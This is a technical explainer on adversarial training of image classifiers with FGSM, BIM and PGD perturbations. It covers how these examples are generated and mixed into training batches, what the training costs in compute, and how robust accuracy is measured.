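# Adversarial training with FGSM and BIM examples: methods, evaluation and common pitfalls

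## What are FGSM and BIM examples, and why train on them?

Adversarial training is a way to make machine-learning models harder to fool. It changes the training inputs slightly, in a direction that raises the model's error, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. Nearly all the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, because changes too faint for a person to notice can alter a classifier's answer. The best-known demonstration, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), starts with a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly. Changing the pixel values by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record made GoogLeNet answer "gibbon" with high confidence.

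Researchers call an input of this kind an adversarial example. Goodfellow and his co-authors made them with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters the whole image in a single step. Two years later, in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced the single step with several small ones and called this the basic iterative method (BIM).

### The classifier, its loss and the budget

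The classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark dataset with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, θ, which determine how it computes the scores.

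The loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how badly the classifier does on an image x whose true label is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training repeatedly draws a small group of images, called a minibatch, computes the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights slightly against that gradient. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values during training by the mean and variance of the current minibatch. During training, the output for one image therefore depends partly on the other images in its minibatch.

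An attacker can also use backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in a neural network, but keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, which is positive if brightening the pixel would raise the loss and negative if darkening it would. The attacker moves the pixels along this gradient to raise the loss, whereas training moves the weights against their gradient to lower it.

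Without a limit, the attacker could substitute a different picture. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, ε, which caps the change to any single value. If δ is the list of changes, every entry must lie between −ε and +ε, written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Each value can change by the full ε regardless of the others, and FGSM relies on this independence. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the cap by sensor precision: if a camera discards differences smaller than ε, a classifier should not respond to them. Experiments usually allow larger changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) allowed changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, now a common setting often written 8/255. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are almost all black or white, it allowed 0.3 of the full range.

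The cap is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person". A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same but can easily exceed the cap. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the cap is more than half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can recover from. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, adopt the cap as a standard test but state that this kind of robustness is not the end goal of secure machine learning.

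### The training goal

With a budget in place, the goal of adversarial training fits on one line:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner problem is to find the change to one image, within the budget and with the weights fixed, that increases the loss most. The outer problem is to find the weights with the lowest worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Ordinary training has only the outer problem and uses the loss at x itself, so it doesn't distinguish between two classifiers that do equally well on clean images, even if they behave very differently on slightly changed ones. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described their procedure as minimising the worst-case error. Mądry and colleagues made the min-max formula central and traced problems of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

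The formula is awkward to optimise because the worst δ shifts whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem removes much of this difficulty. It shows that, for a smooth loss, the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for updating the weights. A program can therefore find the worst image and take an ordinary training step on it. Mądry and colleagues concede that the theorem's conditions fail for real networks, whose loss has kinks and whose worst-case images are only approximate. They rely instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

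The inner maximum is the hard part to compute, because the loss of a deep network is an irregular function of the input. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for networks of useful size, so FGSM and BIM approximate it with relatively little computation.

### FGSM, and the case where it is exact

FGSM pretends that the loss is a straight slope around x. Write g for the gradient ∇ₓL. Then the loss at x + δ is roughly L(θ, x, y) plus the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ, one for each input value. Because the budget applies to each value separately, the attacker can maximise each product separately, by setting δᵢ to +ε where gᵢ is positive and to −ε where it is negative. This gives the formula

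x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

followed by clipping, which pulls any value outside the valid pixel range back to its edge. The size of each gradient entry has dropped out. A pixel with a faint influence on the loss moves as far as a pixel with a strong one, since moving it costs nothing extra. Wong (2022), in *Adversarial*, a set of course notes, describes the same step as steepest ascent under a limit on the largest change.

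FGSM finds the true maximum of the loss for a linear classifier, because the score changes at a constant rate with each input value. With two classes, such a classifier computes a score, w·x + b, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Suppose the true label is positive, so the attacker needs to lower the score. Changing one input value by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ, which lowers it by at most ε|wᵢ|. The total drop is therefore at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁. Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, derives the same bound from Hölder's inequality and shows that δ = −ε · sign(w) attains it.

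This can happen with only three inputs, for example when w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.2), b = −0.4, the label is positive and ε = 0.1. The clean score is 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3, so the classifier is correct.

| Input | Weight | Clean value | FGSM value | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

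The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35 to −0.05, which flips the answer to "negative". A random change of this size would rarely do so, because only one of the eight ways to move the three inputs up or down by 0.1 flips the answer. The average effect of all eight on the score is zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples by showing how small changes to many inputs add up in a linear model. If the weights have average magnitude m and the input has n values, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel changes only slightly. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude. They trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on FGSM images with ε = 0.25.

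Exactness also shows what training on these examples does to a linear model. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, write the worst-case loss in closed form. With labels y = +1 or −1 and the logistic loss it is

log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁]))

This is the ordinary loss with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from the margin. Goodfellow and colleagues printed a version that holds only for positive labels. The classifier in the example would need a clean score above 0.35 to stay correct under attack. The subtraction resembles a standard penalty on large weights, but its effect fades once the model classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, while an ordinary weight penalty continues to apply.

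### When the loss bends

Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for FGSM to work, since their designers favour components that behave linearly and train easily. The attack's success gave this some support. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images made from the MNIST test set. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is linear inside each. The paper found that a clean image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, whereas they would share one if the explanation held in its simple form. It also found that the network was markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random direction.

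These findings are compatible. FGSM only requires the loss to be higher at the end of its step, however unevenly it changes along the way. But if the loss changes unevenly, other perturbations within the budget may raise it more. Tramèr and colleagues compared the changes that a single-step and a multi-step attack made to the same images, using an ordinarily trained Inception v3, a Google image classifier. The average cosine similarity between the changes was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

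An example with one input shows how a single step can fail to increase the loss. Let the loss be d(1 − d), where d is the change to the input and the budget is 1. At d = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM moves the full distance, to d = 1. This step passes over the peak at d = 0.5, and the loss ends at 0, the same as before the attack.

If the attack takes steps of 0.25 and recomputes the slope after each, the first step reaches d = 0.25, where the loss is 0.1875 and the slope is still positive. The second reaches the peak at d = 0.5, where the loss is 0.25. The slope there is zero, so its sign is also zero, and the attack stops with half its budget unused. Landing exactly on the peak is luck. With steps of 0.2, the attack would end up alternating between 0.4 and 0.6, where the loss is 0.24, nearly as high.

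BIM applies this procedure to every pixel at once:

x₀ = x, and then xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₖ, y)) )

Here α is the step size. Clip keeps each value within ε of the *clean* image and inside the valid pixel range, so the total change never exceeds the budget. Kurakin and colleagues worked with pixel values from 0 to 255 and set α = 1. For the number of steps they took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. They chose this rule by rough judgement, to allow enough steps to reach the edge of the budget while keeping the computation manageable. They also noticed that iterative attacks do not always finish at the edge, which is to be expected because the loss is curved.

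The gain from the extra steps depends on the network and the budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs to between 31% and 37% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels. BIM cut it to 26.4% at a budget of 8, a useful but modest gain. In the earlier paper, BIM lost its lead at budgets of about 48 and above, where it made no further progress while FGSM's coarse noise destroyed the content of the picture. BIM's finer changes were also more fragile. When Kurakin and colleagues printed their images and photographed them with a phone, at a budget of 16, the classifier got 49.0% of the BIM images right and 36.4% of the FGSM images, though each figure rests on about a hundred pictures.

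### How PGD differs from BIM

Later work mostly uses a close relative of BIM, the projected gradient descent attack (PGD). It applies the same update and changes the starting point:

x₀ = x + u, where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and +ε

A user can also restart the attack from several random points and keep the most damaging result. The starting point matters because BIM uses only the slope at its current position. For example, if the loss were d² with a budget of 1, the slope at d = 0 would be zero, so FGSM and BIM would never move, but PGD would reach d = 1 or d = −1 from any other starting point.

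Mądry and colleagues used random starts to explore how irregular the inner maximum is. For each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 starting points. The attacks ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They concluded that methods using only gradients are unlikely to find examples much worse for the network than those PGD finds. This conjecture has good experimental support, but they acknowledge that isolated, higher peaks could exist, so the loss that any of these attacks reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum.

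How robust a network appears depends on the attack used to test it. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. With a budget of 8/255 for every attack, the same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD.

The original sources use names and notation that can confuse readers. Tramèr and colleagues call BIM "I-FGSM", and Wong's notes use "PGD" for code that starts from the clean image, which this report calls BIM. The PGD formula printed by Mądry and colleagues takes the gradient at the clean x, but the method needs a new gradient at the current point, xₖ, at each step. Taken literally, the printed formula would repeat the same direction at every step and, given enough steps, arrive at the FGSM image.

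### Why train on these examples

Training on adversarial examples predates FGSM. Szegedy and colleagues, who described such examples in neural networks in 2013, trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Their attack, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes in detail, solved a separate optimisation problem for each image, then solved it again with different settings until the image fooled the network. This was too slow to repeat throughout training, but new examples are needed as the weights change because the old ones may no longer fool the network. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so it roughly doubles the computation in a training step.

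Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to each clean image and its FGSM version. Its error rate on fresh FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training. They also tried adding random noise of the same size to the training images instead, which takes less computation. The error rate on FGSM images was still 86.2% when the training noise was exactly ±ε on each pixel, and 90.4% when it was drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Random noise mostly cancels out, as in the linear example, so the network learns little from it.

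Their second motive was to improve accuracy on ordinary images. FGSM training lowered the test error of the maxout network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network with a better stopping rule averaged 0.782%. This benefit has not carried over to harder data such as ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues trained on ImageNet with a one-step variant of FGSM that pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and accuracy on clean images fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when data are scarce and the model overfits, but hurts when the model already underfits its training set.

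On large datasets, the reason to train on adversarial examples is robustness. When the attack used in training could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, training raised the ImageNet network's accuracy against it from 27.2% to 74.5%, but gave no real protection against iterative attacks such as BIM. Training on BIM examples is the natural response, but it requires one extra gradient computation for each step of the attack, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

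## How are the examples added to a training batch?

A training program makes adversarial examples inside its main loop, just before it updates the weights. In the simplest arrangement, perturbed images take the place of the whole minibatch:

```
for each minibatch of images x with labels y:
    δ ← 0
    repeat N times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the input, θ fixed
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
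        δ ← δ clipped to the range −ε to +ε
        δ ← (x + δ clipped to the valid pixel range) − x
    loss ← average of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the minibatch, δ fixed
    θ ← θ − η · (gradient of loss with respect to θ)
```

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight update. With N = 1 and α = ε, the inner loop is FGSM. With more steps and a smaller α, it is BIM, or PGD if δ starts at a random point. The perturbed image keeps its original label y, on the assumption that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows. The attack also uses y, although Kurakin and colleagues later advised against using the true label in one-step attacks.

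The last two lines treat δ as a constant, even though it depends on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this is unavoidable with FGSM because the derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. The weight update therefore cannot account for how the perturbation will change with the new weights. They also tried smoother perturbations, such as small rotations of the input, for which the gradient can include this change. The regularising effect was weaker, perhaps because those examples were easier to classify.

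### Why each step needs new examples

The program discards the perturbations after each update because they may be weaker against the new weights. For example, a linear classifier with w = (1, −0.2) and b = −0.3 gives a score of 0.08 to an image x = (0.5, 0.6) with a positive label. FGSM with ε = 0.1 darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, which lowers the score to −0.04 and changes the predicted label to negative. One training step on this perturbed image, with the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, changes the weights to about (1.20, 0.16) and b to 0.21. The second weight is now positive, so brightening the second pixel raises the score. The old perturbed image now scores 0.80, while a new FGSM image, with both pixels darkened, scores 0.77.

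Adversarial examples for deep networks also depend on the weights. Kurakin and colleagues trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights and attacked each by changing pixel values by at most 16 brightness levels. Images that fooled one copy also fooled the other 56% to 58% of the time for FGSM and 41% to 46% for BIM, so the BIM examples depended more on the weights that produced them. A single update changes a network far less than these two copies differ, but training makes many thousands of updates. If the program reused a stored set of examples, the network would only have to classify that set correctly, and the loss would not reflect any new weakness.

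Storing perturbations is also awkward when images are randomly cropped and flipped during training, as is common, because a stored perturbation would no longer line up with the pixels. Mądry and colleagues cropped and flipped their CIFAR-10 images this way. Because they drew a new random starting point for the attack each time an image came up, they saw no benefit in restarting the attack several times within one training step.

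### Adding a clean term to the loss

The loop above trains on perturbed images only. Goodfellow and colleagues instead kept every clean image and added its FGSM version, x′, with a weighted sum of the two losses:

c · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − c) · L(θ, x′, y)

They set c to 0.5 as a first guess. It worked well enough that they did not try other values.

Their MNIST result is the historical case for this arrangement, but they also changed the network size and the stopping rule. They enlarged the maxout network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, and they used the error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on clean ones had leveled off. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had 1.14% error. With it, five final runs averaged 0.782%, with four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%.

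On MNIST's 10,000 test images, the whole improvement from the 0.94% error rate is about 16 fewer mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues described the result as statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% error rate of an earlier method that used no adversarial examples. When the trained network misclassified an FGSM image, its average confidence in the wrong answer was 81.4%.

### Replacing part of the batch

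For ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues kept the minibatch at a fixed size, m, and replaced k of its images with their adversarial versions. Each image then appears in a minibatch either clean or perturbed, never both. Their loss separates the number of adversarial images from the weight, λ, that each one carries:

Loss = [ Σ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) over clean images + λ · Σ L(θ, xᵢ′, yᵢ) over adversarial images ] / [ (m − k) + λk ]

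"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" used minibatches of m = 32 images, of which k = 16 were adversarial, and weighted the loss on each adversarial image by λ = 0.3. The clean images therefore have a total weight of 16 and the adversarial images 0.3 × 16 = 4.8. Adversarial images make up half the minibatch but only about 23% of the loss weight (4.8 / 20.8), compared with 50% in Goodfellow's sum. Using the same half-and-half split without λ gives a noticeably different training objective.

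Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value, so their recipe also draws a separate ε for each image. The values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, restricted to between 0 and 16. Their code truncates the distribution at two standard deviations and takes the absolute value of each draw. Small values are therefore more common than large ones, with an average of about 5.8 and half the images getting an ε below about 5.

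Training ran for about 150,000 iterations, the first 10,000 on clean images alone. The researchers used this delay mainly for convenience, so that they could start many experiments from the same partly trained network. They compared delays of 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 iterations. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points across these delays, but longer delays lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4 points. The effect of the 10,000-iteration delay was not statistically significant.

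Kurakin and colleagues chose k = 16 after trying other values. The table shows their results on clean images and on images perturbed by 16 brightness levels. It also lists the share of the loss weight, calculated for λ = 0.3.

| Adversarial images out of 32 | Share of loss weight | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78.2% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 4% | 78.3% | 65.8% |
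| 8 | 9% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
| 16 | 23% | 77.6% | 75.4% |
| 24 | 47% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 32 | 100% | 76.3% | 75.8% |

Four adversarial images per minibatch gave most of the gain in accuracy under attack without lowering clean accuracy. Going from 16 to 32 raised accuracy under attack by 0.4 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points. A half-and-half batch therefore looks sensible against the one-step attack that Kurakin and colleagues used for both training and testing, but the table does not measure resistance to iterative attacks.

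"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" recommends putting clean and adversarial images into the same minibatch before each update, which it considers important for networks with batch normalisation. At test time, these layers switch from the current minibatch's mean and variance to stored averages. If clean and adversarial minibatches alternated, each kind would have its own mean and variance, and the stored averages would match neither. Mixing the images gives every minibatch similar statistics, though these describe the mixture rather than clean or adversarial images alone.

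### Replacing the whole batch

Mądry and colleagues put no clean images in the minibatch, as in the pseudocode above. They made each adversarial example with seven steps of 2 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. Kurakin and colleagues noted that Huang and colleagues had already replaced all the clean images in 2015, on small datasets.

Full replacement follows directly from the min-max objective, which has no separate clean term. In principle it does not need one, because the allowed perturbations include δ = 0, which leaves the image unchanged. The worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on the clean loss, and reducing it lowers that bound. This argument assumes that the attack finds the worst case. FGSM can overshoot a maximum and produce an image with a lower loss than the clean one, and the loss on that image does not bound the clean loss. A clean term is therefore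 a more useful safeguard when the attack is weak.

Leaving clean images out of training lowers clean accuracy, and the drop grows with the budget. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, trained an EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized image classifier, on ImageNet with a budget of 4. Its clean accuracy was 78.2% when they trained only on PGD images and 81.7% when they trained only on clean ones. With a budget of 16, Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, report a much larger drop for a ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers, from 78.9% after ordinary training to 62.3%.

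Xie and Yuille also tested how the share of clean images affects robustness. They began with minibatches that contained a clean and an adversarial version of every image, weighted equally as in Goodfellow's sum. Then they removed 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the clean images, leaving the adversarial ones unchanged. They tested the networks with a 2,000-step PGD attack that pushed each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Accuracy under this attack was 20.9% for the network trained on the full mixture and 39.2% for the network trained without clean images.

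The choice of test attack probably explains most of the conflict with Kurakin's table, where raising the share of adversarial images above half had almost no benefit. Xie and Yuille tested their networks against attacks of 10 to 2,000 steps. As the number of steps grew, the adversarial-only network's accuracy levelled off, while the mixed network's kept falling. The mixed network also depended far more on a strong attack during training. When Xie and Yuille cut the training attack from 30 steps to 5, the mixed network's accuracy fell to about zero, while the adversarial-only network lost 3.3 points.

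This result does not hold in every setting. Xie and Yuille found that models from mixed training also withstood strong attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 8, and they cite other work that found the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their experiment therefore doesn't suggest that a clean term ruins robustness in the common CIFAR-10 setting of 8/255.

### Separate normalisation statistics

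Xie and Yuille traced the damage to batch normalisation rather than to the clean images. Adversarial images produced larger means and variances inside their network than clean images did, so a single set of statistics fitted neither group well. To test this, they gave the network two sets of batch-normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images, and shared all the other layers. Using the adversarial set, the network trained on the full mixture now scored 38.3% against the 2,000-step attack, almost as much as the network trained only on adversarial images.

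In another version of the experiment, Xie and Yuille replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within each image. Clean and adversarial statistics therefore never mix, so the network does not need two sets. Mixed training then reached 39.0% accuracy under attack and 67.5% on clean images, where it beat the adversarial-only network by 5.2 points. Together, the two experiments strongly suggest that normalisation, not the presence of clean images, caused the weakness at this budget.

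If a network has two sets of statistics, someone has to choose between them at test time. Xie and Yuille's network classified 79.3% of clean images correctly with the clean set, but only 64.4% with the adversarial set. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) objects that no oracle can tell whether an incoming image is clean or adversarial. Reporting 79.3% clean accuracy alongside 38.3% robust accuracy would therefore combine the best figures of two different classifiers.

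The choice is easy if the only aim is accuracy on ordinary images, as it was for Xie and colleagues. Their method, AdvProp, works as follows:

1. Attack the clean minibatch, using the auxiliary set of batch-normalisation layers.
2. Compute the loss on the clean images with the main set and on the adversarial images with the auxiliary set.
3. Add the two losses and update all the weights together.
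4. After training, discard the auxiliary set.

AdvProp reversed the loss of clean accuracy that earlier researchers had found on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 reached 76.7% accuracy with ordinary training. Mixing in PGD images with one shared set of statistics lowered this by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4. For the larger ResNet-200, shared statistics lowered accuracy by 1.4 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.8. The attack did not need a random start, since BIM examples did as well as PGD examples or slightly better on three EfficientNet models.

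Separate statistics mattered less for the largest EfficientNets. EfficientNet-B7 reached 84.5% with ordinary training, 85.1% with mixed training and shared statistics, and 85.2% with AdvProp. Xie and colleagues suggest that a large network can learn a common representation of both kinds of image, and that their budget of 4, compared with 16 in earlier work, kept the two kinds closer together. But ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy with shared statistics, so the architecture seems to matter too. These gains show that adversarial examples can be useful extra training data when the network normalises them separately, but they are not evidence of robustness to attack.

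### Counting the cost

The compute needed for a training step depends mainly on the number of gradients, each of which takes one forward-backward pass through the network. With full replacement, an N-step attack takes N + 1 passes per minibatch in total, compared with one for ordinary training.

The number of passes depends on the batch composition. Kurakin's scheme attacks only half the images, so each attack step takes half a pass. Goodfellow's sum also requires a weight gradient for the clean images. A program can compute it during the first attack step, which starts from the same images, or in an extra pass.

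| Composition | Images in the loss, for a minibatch of m | Passes with FGSM | Passes with N-step BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | m | 1 | none needed for an attack; 1 in total |
| Goodfellow's sum | 2m | 2 or 3 | N + 1 or N + 2 |
| Kurakin's half-and-half batch | m | 1.5 | 1 + N/2 |
| Full replacement | m | 2 | N + 1 |

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, give the same N + 1 count for full replacement and also list training times on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training took 780 minutes and training with 7-step PGD took 5,418, a ratio of 6.9 compared with the 8 expected from the count. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports 20 million backpropagations for one-step training and 80 million for 7-step PGD, which matches the expected ratio of 2 to 8. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, describe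 N-step training as N times slower than ordinary training, which leaves out the pass for the weight update. Leaving it out makes little difference for a long attack but would halve the count for FGSM, and Wong and colleagues themselves count two passes for FGSM.

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the extra passes with "free" training, which gets both the input gradient and the weight gradient from each backward pass and updates the perturbation and the weights together. The program trains on each minibatch several times in a row so that the perturbation can build up, and it runs through the dataset proportionally fewer times to keep the total number of updates constant. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes. Each perturbation is slightly out of date because the program computes it from the weights before their latest update. The first perturbation for each new minibatch fits even less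 well because it is left over from the previous minibatch's images.

### Which composition do researchers use now?

Work from 2025 and 2026 usually replaces all the clean examples in a batch with adversarial ones. The robust networks in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) come from free training on the min-max loss, with no separate clean term. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes adversarial training as requiring perturbations for all the training data. *SORA* (2026) includes free training among its baselines, with each minibatch repeated eight times.

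Full replacement has also spread to newer work through shared code and pseudocode. In Wong and colleagues' pseudocode for PGD, free and FGSM training, all three methods update the weights using only the perturbed images. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements their randomised version of FGSM training and other methods, more than twenty in total, in a single codebase. Some of the other methods add a term to the loss, such as a penalty on predictions that differ between neighbouring inputs, so full replacement describes the common baseline rather than every current method. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and minibatches of 128 images, Pan and Yao's basic FGSM training took 1,996 seconds and their PGD training took 6,954 seconds, about 3.5 times as long.

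## How is robust accuracy measured on held-out data?

Comparing the robustness of networks trained by different methods requires a definition of robustness, images not used in training, and attacks strong enough to expose the networks' errors.

The standard measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench* (2021), use this definition, which for n images reads

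robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ min of 1{f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ} over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here f(x) is the predicted class, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 1 if the prediction is correct for every allowed δ and 0 otherwise. Since δ = 0 is allowed, an image that the network misclassifies without an attack counts as 0, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

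### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Exact robust accuracy, like the exact worst-case loss, is generally impractical to compute. Croce and colleagues note that the calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in a practical amount of time. An attack checks only a few of the allowed perturbations. If it succeeds, it proves that the network is vulnerable at that image. If it fails, a different attack might still succeed, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true one.

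Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that, for certain images, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Accuracy under attack gives an upper bound, and the two are occasionally close. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) describe an MNIST network with a proven lower bound of 93.32% and a measured accuracy of 93.96% under their attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. But its designers trained it specifically for certification. For most networks the provable bound is far too low to be useful, and researchers report only the upper bound.

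*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li et al., 2021) attributes the gap between true and measured robustness to three compromises. The budget only roughly approximates what looks the same to a person. The attack maximises a smooth loss because it cannot directly maximise the number of errors, and its search for the maximum is imperfect. The formula above includes the budget, so by that definition only the smooth loss and the imperfect search can make the measured figure too high.

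The choice of loss matters because a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose one perturbed image gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each. Its loss is 0.92, and the prediction is still correct. Another perturbed image gives the true class 0.45 and the other two 0.50 and 0.05. Its loss is 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that keeps the higher-loss image would miss the error. Xia and colleagues found this pattern in an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. In the failed attacks that had raised the loss most, the probability had spread over several wrong classes, none of which was more probable than the true class.

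### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Many papers report an attack success rate instead, usually the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. If an image that starts out wrong also counts as wrong under attack, then

attack success rate = 1 − (robust accuracy / clean accuracy)

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, and Croce and Hein measured its robust accuracy as 44.04%. The attack success rate, which counts only images the network classifies correctly without the attack, is therefore 49.5%. Under attack, the network misclassifies 56.0% of all test images.

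An attack's success rate can rank networks in the wrong order. A network with 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy has a success rate of 33%. A much worse network, with 50% clean and 45% robust accuracy, has a success rate of 10%, because it leaves the attacker fewer correct answers to overturn. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that papers differ on whether an image must start out correctly classified to count as an adversarial example. Reporting robust accuracy next to clean accuracy avoids both problems.

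### Choosing the network before the final test

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The experimenter sets aside some of the training images as a validation set before training starts, because a network fits the images it trains on, including their perturbed versions. Its robust accuracy on those images is therefore too high to guide decisions.

During training, the program saves the weights at intervals and attacks each saved version, called a checkpoint, on the validation images. The final test uses the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. The validation attack needs several steps because a network trained on FGSM examples can abruptly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while its clean and FGSM accuracy stay high. Selecting by either of these could pick a network with no real robustness.

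The check adds little computation. Ten steps of PGD on 1,000 validation images take 10,000 gradient computations, one per image per step. One epoch of FGSM training, a full pass through the other 49,000 images, takes 98,000, or two per image.

The experimenter doesn't use the test images until every choice is final, then runs the full set of attacks on them once. If someone compared 100 checkpoints on the test set and reported the best result, it would be partly luck, because the best checkpoint is likely to be one that happened to suit those particular images. Choosing the learning rate or the training method by test results causes the same problem.

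*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) suggested running attacks for 1,000 steps with at least 10 random starts. Carlini later withdrew that page in favour of the joint guidelines of 2019, which recommend checking that doubling the number of steps does not make the attack succeed more often, rather than using a fixed number of steps.

### Counting the worst case for each image

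With several attacks or restarts, the formula takes the minimum over them separately for each image, so an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack and every restart. The following example uses five images, two restarts of PGD and one gradient-free attack.

| Image | No attack | PGD, first start | PGD, second start | Gradient-free attack | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
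| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | right | no |
| 3 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

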